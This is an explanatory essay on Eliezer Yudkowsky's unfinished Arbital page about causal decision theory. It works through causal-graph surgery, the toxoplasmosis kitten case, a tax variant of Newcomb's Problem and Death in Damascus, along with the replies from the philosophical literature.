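# Yudkowsky's Arbital page "Causal decision theories"

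## The page, the causal rule and the kitten example

According to causal decision theory (CDT), a rational agent should judge each option by what the act would cause and treat everything else as fixed. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper helped establish the theory in a 1978 paper, and by 2016 it had more academic support than any other decision theory. In most everyday decisions, it leads to the same choice as its rivals. CDT and its rivals lead to different choices when an act is a sign of something it does not cause, such as an illness the agent already has or someone else's earlier prediction of the act.

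The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote "Causal decision theories" as a reference page for Arbital, a website that its makers hoped would succeed Wikipedia. The page's only date is in a remark that causal decision theory (CDT) was dominant "as of 2016". That fits the period, about 2015 to 2017, when Yudkowsky and several colleagues did much of their writing for the site, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*. Work on Arbital then stopped, and the site decayed until nobody could register or log in, as the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong recounted in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. In February 2025 that team moved the public pages to LessWrong, with help from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. The Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site, also hosts a copy.

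The page belonged to a larger guide to logical decision theory, a newer rival of CDT that Yudkowsky favours. He never finished the guide, and an editor's note on its landing page, LessWrong's *Guide to logical decision theory*, describes it as work in progress that "didn't lead anywhere". The causal page is also unfinished. It has placeholders for diagrams and ends with a list of parts still to be written, including the history of the theory and the critique of it from logical decision theory. The page gives the causal rule, a method for computing it and some cases where it goes wrong, but the argument those cases were meant to support appears only on the guide's other pages.

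### Three ways to suppose an act

Almost all decision theorists start from expected utility, the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that option. In symbols:

E[U | a] = Σ U(o) · P(o | a)

Here a is the act, U(o) is the value of an outcome o, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Everyone agrees that the probabilities in the last term should depend on the act, but they disagree about how. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT's distinctive claim is that the dependence must be causal, not merely evidential.

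Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs outcomes by their probability given the news that the agent acted in a certain way. CDT weighs them by what the physical act would bring about, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories on which agents should choose as if they control the output of their decision algorithm wherever it runs or someone predicts it. When deciding whether to vote, a CDT agent considers what one more ballot would change, which is usually nothing, while an LDT agent considers what would change if everyone who reasons the same way also voted.

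Yudkowsky describes EDT as what people get by accident when they write down expected utility in the most obvious way. The formula above uses an ordinary conditional probability, which measures what one should believe on learning something. Deciding by this formula means choosing the act that would be the best news to learn one had done.

He illustrates the difference between the first two rules with a borrowed pair of sentences about the murder of John F. Kennedy, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" and "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have." Almost everyone would accept the first, because somebody certainly shot Kennedy, and if it wasn't Oswald, it was someone else. The second is about what would have happened if Oswald hadn't shot him, and anyone who thinks Oswald acted alone should reject it.

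The two sentences call for different operations on one's beliefs. Suppose a historian thinks there is a 1% chance that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy. To assess the first sentence, she discards the 99% of her belief in which he did and scales the remaining 1% up to 100%. Kennedy was still shot in nearly all of that remainder, so P(K | not-O) is close to 1, where O is "Oswald shot Kennedy" and K is "Kennedy was shot". To assess the second, she keeps the world as it was up to Oswald's decision, changes only that decision, and lets events run forward. The resulting conditional is usually written not-O □→ K, and its probability is low if she believes Oswald acted alone.

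Yudkowsky explains both operations correctly but then swaps their results in one sentence. He writes that a believer in the lone gunman should give the counterfactual a high probability and P(K | not-O) a low one. This contradicts what he wrote a few lines earlier, where P(K | not-O) is "quite high", and anyone who first meets the notation there will learn it backwards. Nothing later depends on the mistake, and it does not recur in Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists*, where K instead means "somebody else shot Kennedy". With either meaning of K, the conditional probability should be high and the probability of the counterfactual low.

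LessWrong's *Causal Decision Theory*, a newer and separate page, adds a third conditional for LDT, in which one imagines that Oswald's decision algorithm outputs "do not shoot" wherever it runs and that the rest of the universe is consistent with that output. Kennedy lives longer under this supposition, as he does when one changes only the physical act. The Oswald case therefore distinguishes EDT from CDT well but is a poor illustration of what LDT adds, because it involves no copy or predictor of Oswald.

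A reader commenting on LessWrong's *Logical decision theories* disputed that the two sentences use different kinds of conditional, arguing that they differ only in their background information. Someone who asserts the first takes for granted that somebody shot Kennedy, while someone who asserts the second sets aside everything from the day of the murder onwards and reasons from a model of how such events come about. That seems right, but the distinction still matters because an agent needs a rule for which facts to set aside and which mechanisms to keep, and CDT proposes one.

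### Surgery on a causal graph

Applying the rule "Change the decision and let events run forward" requires knowing how events run. Yudkowsky complains that many academic discussions of CDT take the counterfactual probabilities as "heaven-sent". He would rather compute them, using the theory of causal models developed by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others.

Such a model is built on a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. The arrows cannot form a loop. Pearl's standard example has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and, separately, whether the sprinkler comes on. Either can make the sidewalk wet, which makes it slippery.

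season → {rain, sprinkler} → sidewalk wet → slippery

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones present. No arrow joins rain and sprinkler, so if we already know the season, learning that it rained doesn't help us guess whether the sprinkler is on. No arrow runs directly from the season to the slipperiness either, so once we know the sidewalk is wet, the season makes no difference to our chance of falling. Less obviously, if we see a wet sidewalk and suspect rain, learning that the sprinkler was running should make us think rain less likely, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water.

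A full causal model adds numbers to the diagram: for each variable, the probability of each of its values given the values of its parents, the variables with arrows running directly into it. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) · P(x₂ | pa₂) · … · P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here Xᵢ is a variable, xᵢ is a value it takes, and paᵢ stands for the values of Xᵢ's parents. For the sidewalk example, the product is P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet).

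Counterfactual surgery, for which Pearl's notation is do(), means setting one variable by hand, cutting the arrows into it, and recomputing only what lies downstream. In the formula a single factor drops out:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xⱼ = xⱼ)) = the product of P(xᵢ | paᵢ) over every i except j

This holds for states in which Xⱼ has the value we gave it, and all other states get probability zero. The deleted factor, P(xⱼ | paⱼ), describes how the variable's ordinary causes determined it before the surgery. All the other mechanisms in the model stay the same, so surgery can change the probabilities of the variable's direct and indirect effects, but never those of its causes.

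Invented figures can illustrate the difference from ordinary conditioning. Suppose half the year is a dry season, when each day has a 10% chance of rain and a 60% chance that the sprinkler is on, and the other half is a wet season, when those chances are 50% and 20%. A passer-by who sees the sprinkler running should put the odds of it being the dry season at three to one, and the chance of rain at 20%. A gardener who turns the sprinkler on by hand, without looking at the calendar or the sky, learns nothing about the season, so she should still put the chance of rain at the yearly average of 30%.

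The product formula is not what makes a model causal, though Yudkowsky's presentation could give that impression. As a reader pointed out in the comments on LessWrong, any probabilistic graph has a product of this kind, whether or not its arrows stand for causes. One could draw an arrow from the wet sidewalk to the rain, fill in the matching numbers, and reproduce every observed frequency of rain and wetness. But do() applied to that graph would imply that emptying a bucket on the sidewalk raises the chance of rain. The surgery is reliable only if the arrows match the real causes, and the agent has to get the arrows from somewhere other than the formula.

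With do() in hand, the causal version of expected utility needs just one substitution:

E[U | do(a)] = Σ U(o) · P(o | do(a))

As the same comment thread notes, Pearl showed that one can replace do() with ordinary conditioning on an extra variable that records whether somebody has intervened. CDT is distinctive because it treats one's own act as such an intervention, as though it came from outside the causal history that produced it.

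### The kitten

Yudkowsky uses the Toxoplasmosis Dilemma as an example of a choice on which EDT and CDT disagree. A parasite that cats often carry makes the people it infects enjoy petting cats more. An agent must decide whether to pet a cute kitten that is certain to be free of the parasite. In an experiment with this set-up, 20% of the people who petted the kitten were infected, compared with 10% of those who did not. The harm of being infected far outweighs the pleasure of petting a kitten.

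The example assumes that the parasite makes humans fonder of cats, a finding that may have failed to replicate, as the Arbital introduction for computer scientists notes. Yudkowsky wanted to replace two older puzzles, Solomon's Problem and the Smoking Lesion, which had done much to turn philosophers from EDT to CDT. The Smoking Lesion stipulates that smoking does not cause lung cancer, and Solomon's Problem stipulates that a king does not make rebellion more likely by stealing another person's spouse. LessWrong's *Toxoplasmosis dilemma* explains that such stipulations contradict what readers already believe about causes and can confuse newcomers. Readers can much more easily accept that a kitten without the parasite infects nobody.

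The introduction for computer scientists assigns dollar values to the outcomes. Being free of the infection is worth $100, having it is worth $0, and petting the kitten adds $1 either way. The agent's chance of infection is 10% beforehand and 20% given that it pets the kitten.

An EDT agent asks what it should expect on hearing that it had petted the kitten. With probability 0.8 it is healthy and has had its dollar's worth of pleasure, and with probability 0.2 it has the pleasure alone:

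0.8 × $101 + 0.2 × $1 = $81

It uses the 10% figure for refraining, which gives 0.9 × $100 = $90. So it leaves the kitten alone, giving up a certain dollar to avoid bad news about a disease it either already has or does not have.

The 10% figure stands for two slightly different quantities. If it is the chance before anyone acts, and petting raises it to 20%, then refraining must lower it a little. For example, if a quarter of people pet, the rate among the others has to be about 6.7% for the average to be 10%, and refraining is worth about $93. On the causal page, the 10% is instead the rate among those who refrained, which makes the $90 exact but puts the starting chance somewhere between 10% and 20%. The EDT agent refrains either way, so the round figures do no harm as long as the reader keeps the two quantities distinct.

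A CDT agent performs surgery. In the causal graph one path runs from infection through fondness for cats to petting, and another from infection to ill health. To evaluate do(pet), the agent cuts the arrow into petting. The infection lies upstream of the cut, so its probability stays at 10% whichever act the agent considers:

do(pet): 0.9 × $101 + 0.1 × $1 = $91

do(refrain): 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $0 = $90

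The CDT agent pets the kitten. Petting comes out exactly $1 ahead at any probability of infection, not just 10%, as long as both lines use the same one. In this sense CDT gets the case right, and most decision theorists agree that it does. An LDT agent also pets the kitten, because a different output from its algorithm would not have kept the parasite away. The example therefore counts against EDT but has no bearing on the choice between CDT and LDT.

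A defender of EDT can reply that the agent in the example has ignored something it knows. The 20% figure is right for an outside observer, who can see the petting but not the feelings behind it. The agent, however, knows whether it has already felt an urge to pet the kitten. If the urge carries all the evidence about infection, then an agent that feels it faces a 20% chance whatever it does next. Petting is then worth $81 and refraining $80 even under the evidential rule, so the agent pets the kitten. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of the impulse, and a LessWrong commenter raised a version of it against this example.

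The reply is a good one where it applies. It needs an agent that can read its own inclinations well enough for the act to add nothing further, and people often find out what they want by seeing what they do. Yudkowsky considers a cleverer EDT agent too, one that notices that all agents of its kind refrain, so that its own refraining shows nothing about its health. That agent still leaves the kitten alone, since the news that it had petted would be worse than the news that it had not. There is something odd about its position all the same. Had it known the day before that it would meet the kitten, it would have preferred to commit itself to petting, because petting in fulfilment of an earlier commitment is no sign of infection. The pleasure is the same and the parasite is where it was, yet the agent's verdict changes with the hour at which it settles the matter. I would not rest the whole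 case against EDT on the kitten, but

 the tickle defence rescues only agents with unusually good self-knowledge.

CDT has its own difficulty here, with the amounts rather than the ranking. Under its formula, the agent expects $91 for petting the kitten. Yet people who pet it have the infection 20% of the time, so the agent should expect $81. The $10 difference is the extra ten percentage points of risk multiplied by the $100 that health is worth. The formula omits it because surgery cuts the link between the act and its causes, so the agent learns nothing about itself from its own choice. The Arbital introduction suggests that the intuitively correct values are $81 for petting and $80 for refraining. On this view, the agent takes its choice as evidence that it is probably less healthy than it thought, and then uses that updated belief to compare both acts.

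Yudkowsky's imagined CDT agent on the causal page does reason this way. After deciding to pet the kitten, it realises that its chance of infection is 20%, and adds that the chance would still have been 20% had it held back. But the formula contains no step for that second thought. An agent that computes expected utilities once, without treating its own emerging choice as evidence, stops at $91. This might be called first-pass CDT. To reach $81, the agent would also have to observe its own inclination and recalculate.

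The error is harmless when the agent is deciding only about the kitten, because it raises the calculated value of both options by the same $10. It would matter if the agent had to make another decision at the same time, such as whether to pay for a benefit that is worth having only if the agent is healthy. The agent would then value that benefit using a 90% chance of being healthy, when the true chance is 80%.

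## Newcomb's Problem with a tax choice

Yudkowsky's example of such a double decision builds on Newcomb's Problem. In the original puzzle, an agent faces an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor, which Yudkowsky calls Omega, has already forecast the choice and left. Omega put the million in the closed box if it forecast one-boxing, and left it empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows these rules and wants as much money as possible.

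The physicist William Newcomb thought of the puzzle in 1960. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), it reached the philosopher Robert Nozick through a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick then introduced it to other philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). The two principles are to maximise expected utility and to take an option that does better than the alternatives whatever the state of the world. They conflict here if one calculates expected utility with ordinary conditional probabilities. Decision theorists now call a problem Newcomblike when the agent's choice is correlated with the outcome by some route other than the act's physical effects. The kitten example also fits this definition, with a parasite playing the predictor's role.

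The original argument for one-boxing, as summarised in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, is that people who take only the closed box tend to walk away rich, while people who take both tend to walk away poor. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version in which the agent is 95% confident in the forecast. The evidential formula then gives:

one box: 0.95 × $1,000,000 + 0.05 × $0 = $950,000

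two boxes: 0.05 × $1,001,000 + 0.95 × $1,000 = $51,000

Omega doesn't have to be nearly that good. The evidential formula favours one-boxing as soon as the forecast is more than 50.05% reliable.

Two-boxers reply that the closed box is already full or already empty. The agent gets the contents of that box either way, so its choice only determines whether it also gets the $1,000. Nozick strengthened the argument by imagining a well-wisher who can see inside the closed box. She would advise taking both boxes whether it was full or empty, so the agent already knows what a better-informed friend would say.

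The philosopher Brian Skyrms noticed a related oddity: an EDT agent would pay a large sum to avoid seeing into the closed box before choosing. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and Omega would probably have foreseen that and left the closed box empty. If it pays $100,000 to stay ignorant and then one-boxes, it still expects $850,000. One-boxers can answer that this is a good price for a likely million, and two-boxers can answer that Omega is rewarding something other than good choices, but neither answer is likely to persuade the other side.

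The Arbital page describes CDT as academically dominant. CDT recommends two-boxing, so philosophers' views on Newcomb's Problem are a rough test of that claim. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% one box, and 31% gave some other answer. These percentages exclude the 714 of 1,785 respondents who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Two-boxing was well short of a majority overall, but 73% of the 48 decision theorists favoured it and 21% favoured one-boxing, according to the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

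"Dominant" therefore seems fair for decision theorists, though the sample is small, but too strong for philosophers in general. The survey question was also about boxes rather than theories, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other. Some defenders of EDT take both boxes, and Wolfgang Spohn has constructed a causal model in which CDT recommends taking one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy provides more direct evidence, calling CDT the prevailing form of decision theory among those who distinguish it from EDT.

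### The four buttons

In Yudkowsky's extended version, the agent loses half its winnings to tax unless it pays a $900 fee. It presses one of four buttons to choose both its boxes and whether to pay the fee. The first two columns of figures below are Yudkowsky's after-tax payoffs, and the last gives the expected value if the closed box has a 2/3 chance of being full.

| Button | One-boxing predicted (box full) | Two-boxing predicted (box empty) | Expected value at 2/3 |
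|---|---:|---:|---:|
| W: both boxes, no fee | $500,500 | $500 | $333,833 |
| X: closed box only, no fee | $500,000 | $0 | $333,333 |
| Y: both boxes, pay fee | $1,000,100 | $100 | $666,767 |
| Z: closed box only, pay fee | $999,100 | −$900 | $665,767 |

The 2/3 comes from Yudkowsky's assumption that two-thirds of the general population take only the closed box. First-pass CDT uses this figure for all four buttons, because surgery on the agent's act does not change the earlier prediction. The expected payoff for Y is 2/3 × $1,000,100 + 1/3 × $100, or about $666,767. This is the highest of the four, so the agent presses Y.

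If Omega has predicted correctly, the closed box is empty and the agent gets $100. Pressing W would have left it with $500. The agent paid $900 to avoid $500 of tax because it was counting on a million dollars, even though its own choice is evidence that the money is not there. The same kind of error was harmless in the kitten example, but here it changes which button the agent presses.

The fee looks attractive even if the agent has very little hope of a full box. Writing p for the probability that the closed box is full, the values of the two two-boxing buttons are:

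W = $500 + $500,000 × p

Y = $100 + $1,000,000 × p

Y has the higher expected payoff when $500,000 × p is more than $400, so the agent pays whenever its prior p is above 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. The exact figure of 2/3 therefore hardly matters, and the agent would have chosen the same button with a prior of 2%.

### Noticing the first impulse

Yudkowsky's first repair, self-updating CDT, lets the agent treat its own leaning as evidence. The agent calculates as before and notices an impulse to press Y. Since Y means taking both boxes and Omega is good at predicting choices, the agent lowers its probability that the closed box is full. It then recalculates all four values with the new probability. If a different button now has the highest value, the agent updates on its new impulse and repeats the process until its choice is stable.

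Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake for only one two-boxer in 10,000. After noticing its impulse to choose Y, the agent puts the chance of a full box at 0.01%. W is then worth $550, Y $200, X $50 and Z −$800, so the agent switches to W. W also means taking both boxes, so noticing the new impulse doesn't change the estimate, and the agent stays with W. An agent that began by leaning towards Z would also end up choosing W. It would first think the box almost certainly full and switch to Y for the extra $1,000, then infer from this new impulse that the box is almost certainly empty and switch to W.

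The repair changes which button the agent presses only if Omega mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,250 two-boxers for one-boxers. If Omega were wrong about 1 in 100, the updated agent would value Y at $10,100 and W at $5,500. It would still pay the fee, and it would be right to, since a 1% chance of saving half a million dollars in tax is worth far more than $400. In that case, the repair would correct the agent's forecast of its own wealth without changing its choice.

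The repaired agent still always takes the open box, however accurate Omega is, because at every value of p, W is worth $500 more than X and Y is worth $1,000 more than Z. Arntzenius (2007) notes in *No Regrets* that CDT favours taking both boxes in the original problem, whatever the agent believes about their contents. The repaired agent saves its $400 and ends up with $500, while an agent that Omega correctly expects to press Z ends up with $999,100.

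Yudkowsky compares this repair to the tickle defence of EDT, which Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey developed in the early 1980s. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent's beliefs and desires play the part that the urge to pet played with the kitten, because Eells reasoned that whatever lets the predictor foresee a rational agent's choice must work through them. If T stands for the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires, then:

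P(box full | one-box, T) = P(box full | two-box, T) = P(box full | T)

With the same probability on both sides, even the evidential formula favours taking the extra $1,000. An EDT agent with this much self-knowledge would therefore take both boxes. If it also knew that Omega expects its kind of agent to two-box, it would press W.

Both proposals have the agent watch its own inclinations, but for different reasons. An EDT agent needs this self-knowledge to remove the correlation between its act and the prediction. A CDT agent already ignores that correlation by performing surgery, so it needs self-knowledge only to choose a sensible value for p. The CDT repair is much less demanding because the agent only has to notice which way it is leaning.

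The EDT version can fail even for an agent that reflects carefully. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the act stops being evidence only as the agent becomes certain what it will do. An undecided EDT agent drifts towards one-boxing, and the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks as it becomes more sure. When the gap reaches 0.1 percentage points, the evidence for a million is worth exactly $1,000, so the two options tie and the agent stops deliberating, close to certain that it will take one box. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that a rational agent would not stop thinking just because its options had tied. If it keeps examining its attitudes, the gap keeps shrinking and it ends up taking both boxes. But Huttegger accepts that this may fail if the agent believes the predictor knows more than it does about how it makes decisions.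 Many people would imagine Omega that way, so the tickle defence is weak in the problem it was meant to solve.

### What the agent should already know

Many defenders of CDT would say that an agent that presses Y has misapplied the theory. James Joyce, following Skyrms's approach to deliberation, argues that a fully rational choice must use all the available information. The impulse to take both boxes gives the agent information about the closed box without any effort, and the agent that presses Y has failed to use it.

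Other causal theorists reach the same result by requiring a choice to be self-ratifying, meaning that it still has the highest expected utility when the agent assumes it will make that choice. With a near-perfect Omega, only W is self-ratifying. If the agent assumes it will press X or Z, it should conclude that the box is almost certainly full and that Y would pay more. If it assumes it will press Y, it should conclude that the box is almost certainly empty and that W would pay more.

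This reply deals with the wasted fee, but accepting it means admitting that the formula E[U | do(a)] is incomplete without a rule about which beliefs to use. Causal theorists also disagree about that rule. Brad Armendt allows a rational agent to stop deliberating early when time pressure or other burdens require it, so an agent in a hurry might still press Y. Arntzenius rejects the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, but he finds standard CDT unsatisfactory and proposes a deliberational theory to replace it.

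The 2/3 prior is also a strange starting point for an agent that understands its own reasoning. The prior describes the general population, but this agent knows that it follows CDT. It can see from the table that W beats X and Y beats Z in both columns, so it knows without using any probabilities that it will take both boxes, and it only has to decide about the fee. A near-perfect Omega will have known this too, so the agent should start with p close to zero. Even a single pass through the formula then leads to W.

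Yudkowsky's example works only for an agent that has not yet considered which act its own theory recommends. Such agents are easy to imagine, and the philosopher Isaac Levi's view implies that all agents should be like this. He held that people cannot properly assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating. On that view, the agent could use neither its knowledge of its own theory nor its first impulse, and the population figure might be the best it had. Joyce replies that deliberating agents may sensibly have such beliefs, even though CDT does not need them to calculate expected utility. Joyce seems right about an agent that can read the answer off a table.

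It is harder for the agent to know its choice in advance when no option is best in every column. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an example in which the agent may take one of three boxes. One box is transparent and always contains £100. The contents of the other two depend on a reliable predictor's forecast.

| Choice | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
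| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts by thinking the three predictions equally likely, red is worth about £103 and the others £100. The agent notices that it favours red and concludes that the predictor foresaw red, which makes green better. Favouring green then makes the transparent box better. Once it favours the transparent box, every option is worth £100 and it has no reason to switch again.

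That sequence assumes the agent changes its mind completely at each step. If it shifts its beliefs a little at a time, it can instead settle on a 2/3 probability of taking red and 1/3 of taking green. Each is then worth £110, more than the transparent box offers. Yudkowsky says to keep recalculating until the choice is stable but doesn't specify how large the steps should be, and here their size can determine where the agent ends up.

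## Death in Damascus and the survival ticket

Self-updating CDT eventually settled on a choice in the three-box problem, but it may never settle in the dilemma called Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus meets Death, who looks surprised and then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

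Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, dates the tale to the ninth century or earlier. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, turned it into a decision problem. In their version, Death works from an appointment book that he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book names the city he is in, and the man knows all of this. Yudkowsky assumes that the man will die in whichever city he ends up in.

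| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | dies | lives |
| Flee to Aleppo | lives | dies |

Unlike in Newcomb's Problem, neither option is better in both columns. The man's choice depends entirely on where he thinks Death will be, which depends on where he thinks he will go.

### Round the loop

On the companion page, *Death in Damascus*, Yudkowsky supposes that the man originally saw only a 0.01% chance that he would suddenly leave for Aleppo. After the warning, he therefore thinks Damascus is 99.99% likely to be the fatal city. Under first-pass CDT, he flees to Aleppo, almost certain that he will survive, although his real chance is zero.

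A self-updating agent notices that it is leaning towards Aleppo and infers that Death will be there. Damascus now looks safe, so the agent leans towards staying. It then infers that Death will be in Damascus, so Aleppo looks safe again. Neither choice is self-ratifying, so an agent that changes its mind completely at every step will alternate between them forever.

As with the three boxes, smaller steps can stop the loop by bringing the agent to a point where both options look equally good. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) works through a version in which survival is worth $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If the agent starts out 90% sure that it will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. It becomes more inclined to flee, which makes fleeing less attractive. It settles at a 50.05% chance of staying, where each option is worth $499.50.

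These are the agent's beliefs about what it will do. It still needs a way to choose a city.

### Letting chance decide

Yudkowsky's second repair lets the agent use a mixed strategy, such as staying or fleeing with equal probability. William Harper defended this answer in 1986. If the man expects to follow a 50:50 draw, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he has no reason to change his plan.

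However, it gives him no reason to prefer that plan either. If he stays with probability q, he calculates his chance of survival as:

q × 1/2 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2

The answer is the same for every q, including 0 and 1, so every mixture looks equally good. But if he settled on a 0.9 probability of staying, he would infer that Death was probably in Damascus and would want to flee. Only the 50:50 mixture is consistent with the beliefs that made it acceptable. CDT therefore needs an extra rule for breaking such ties in favor of the self-consistent mixture.

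Causal theorists disagree about this rule. Soares and Levinstein report that James Joyce lets an agent at this point choose either city, or toss a coin with any bias, while Arntzenius thinks CDT tells the agent only what to believe. Armendt sees an ordinary tie, which the man has to break. He also mentions Paul Weirich's objection that Death might punish people who randomise by coming for them wherever they are. The mixed strategy would then be useless, but the man would still have to choose a city.

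### The ticket

Yudkowsky raised a different objection in conversation with Joyce. Suppose the man can also buy, as part of the same decision, a $1 ticket that pays $10 if he survives, which gives him four options. The last two columns show how much money he expects if he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, and how much he actually gets.

| Option | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo | Expected money | Actual money |
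|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stay, no ticket | dies, $0 | lives, $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Stay, buy ticket | dies, −$1 | lives, +$9 | +$4 | −$1 |
| Flee, no ticket | lives, $0 | dies, $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Flee, buy ticket | lives, +$9 | dies, −$1 | +$4 | −$1 |

The ticket seems to add $4 whichever city he chooses, so he buys it and picks the city at random. But the example assumes that Death has foreseen the random draw too, so the man is certain to die and his estate to lose $1. On the companion page the ticket returns $11, which raises the expected gain to $4.50 and leaves the loss at $1. Once he sees the result of the draw, he should also be willing to sell the ticket back for a cent.

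In the tax example, a better estimate of what was in the box was enough to save the fee. Here the man already estimates correctly that he and Death each have a 50% chance of being in either city. His mistake is to treat the two locations as independent. Surgery on his act holds Death's location fixed while his own varies, so he assigns half the probability to outcomes in which they are in different cities, which never happens. Watching his own inclinations more closely would not correct this.

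A defender of CDT can accept the calculation and deny that it is a mistake. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes Joyce as saying that agents must use all the available evidence "relevant to the question about what your acts are likely to cause", which doesn't include all the evidence they have. The man knows that he and Death will end up in the same city, but on the causal view this doesn't mean that riding to Aleppo would bring Death there. This position is consistent, but it has the strange result that the man expects to die and will still pay almost $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if he survives.

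The argument also depends on how accurately Death predicts. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) questions whether anyone could simulate unstable deliberation almost perfectly, because tiny errors might grow as the agent keeps changing its mind. That is a reasonable doubt about predicting people, but the argument can work with a much less accurate Death. If Death is right with probability r, the ticket is worth $10 × (1 − r) on average. At a price of $1, the man loses money on average if r is above 90%. At $4.90, which he would still pay, he loses money on average if r is above 51%.

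Yudkowsky's other complaint is that the man will want to turn back. If the draw sends him to Aleppo, he can infer on the road that Aleppo is fatal and Damascus is safe. If he turns round, he can infer the opposite. The mixed strategy was stable only until he learned the result of the draw.

Armendt's defence of CDT against a related example suggests an answer. He argues that CDT endorses an act relative to the agent's beliefs at the time, so a later change in its advice is not a contradiction. This seems right, but the traveller still has no plan he will want to carry out. He needs a way to commit himself to the result of the draw, and the repaired theory doesn't provide one.

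### Does the seller simply know more?

Losing a bet to someone with inside information doesn't make a person irrational. The man might reasonably offer this defense if the ticket seller had read Death's book and knew which city it named. But the seller only needs to know that Death predicts correctly, and the man knows that too.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, answer the same objection with a case in which nobody dies. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are 75% accurate. A box that the buyer takes therefore contains $3 only a quarter of the time, and buying it loses 25 cents on average:

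0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

A CDT agent buys one anyway. It knows that at least one box contains money, so it must give one of them at least a 50% chance of being full. That box seems to be worth at least 50 cents more than its price. To remove any information advantage for the seller, Oesterheld and Conitzer have an outside predictor fill the boxes and give them to a seller who never looks inside, and the buyer still loses money on average.

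They then add an earlier choice. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The CDT agent expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept its money by refusing both offers. On Monday it judges Tuesday's purchase just as an outsider would, so it cannot be losing money because the seller knows something it doesn't.

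An unpredictable coin would help the buyer in the basic version, because the seller could no longer tell which box to leave empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a CDT agent never strictly prefers to use such a coin. They also describe a seller who empties both boxes if she sees the buyer randomising. The agent then has a causal reason not to randomise, and goes back to buying a box at a loss.

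### A coin that Death cannot foresee

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), the philosopher Arif Ahmed added an unpredictable coin to the Damascus story. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin that sends the man to Damascus or Aleppo. Death can predict whether he will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. If the man refuses, Death will foresee which city he chooses. The coin therefore raises his chance of survival from about zero to 50%.

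CDT still tells him not to buy it. In Soares and Levinstein's version, survival is worth $1,000, travel is free and the coin costs $1. If x is the probability that Death is in Aleppo, the values are:

stay: $1,000 × x

flee: $1,000 × (1 − x)

buy the coin: $500 − $1 = $499

Whatever x is, at least one of staying and fleeing is worth $500 or more, so CDT never ranks the coin first. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would refuse the coin in practice. The example is simpler than the ticket argument because the man really can improve his chances by using the coin, and CDT recommends saving the dollar instead.

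In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu replies that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can foresee every choice but not a coin toss. He argues that under several possible explanations, it is no longer clear that the man should buy the coin.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more detailed defence in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that a CDT agent who cannot decide already works like a coin, because something in its head eventually has to break the tie. The result then depends on whether Death can foresee the tie-break or the coin toss. Schwarz values survival at 10 and death at 0, and initially assumes that CDT recommends indecision.

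| What Death can foresee | Average result for CDT | Average result for EDT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only (Ahmed's case) | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does better only in Ahmed's case. Schwarz then argues that CDT doesn't recommend indecision there. An undecided man knows he will die, so choosing either city outright looks better than remaining undecided. As soon as he leans towards one city, the other looks better. If he is certain he will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo seems to offer the same chance of survival without the fee. No choice is stable, so CDT recommends nothing. Schwarz admits that this is awkward and suggests ranking the unstable options, which would put buying the coin first. He has also written that decision theory should provide instructions for building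 an ideal agent, and that these should cover cases where no option is stable.

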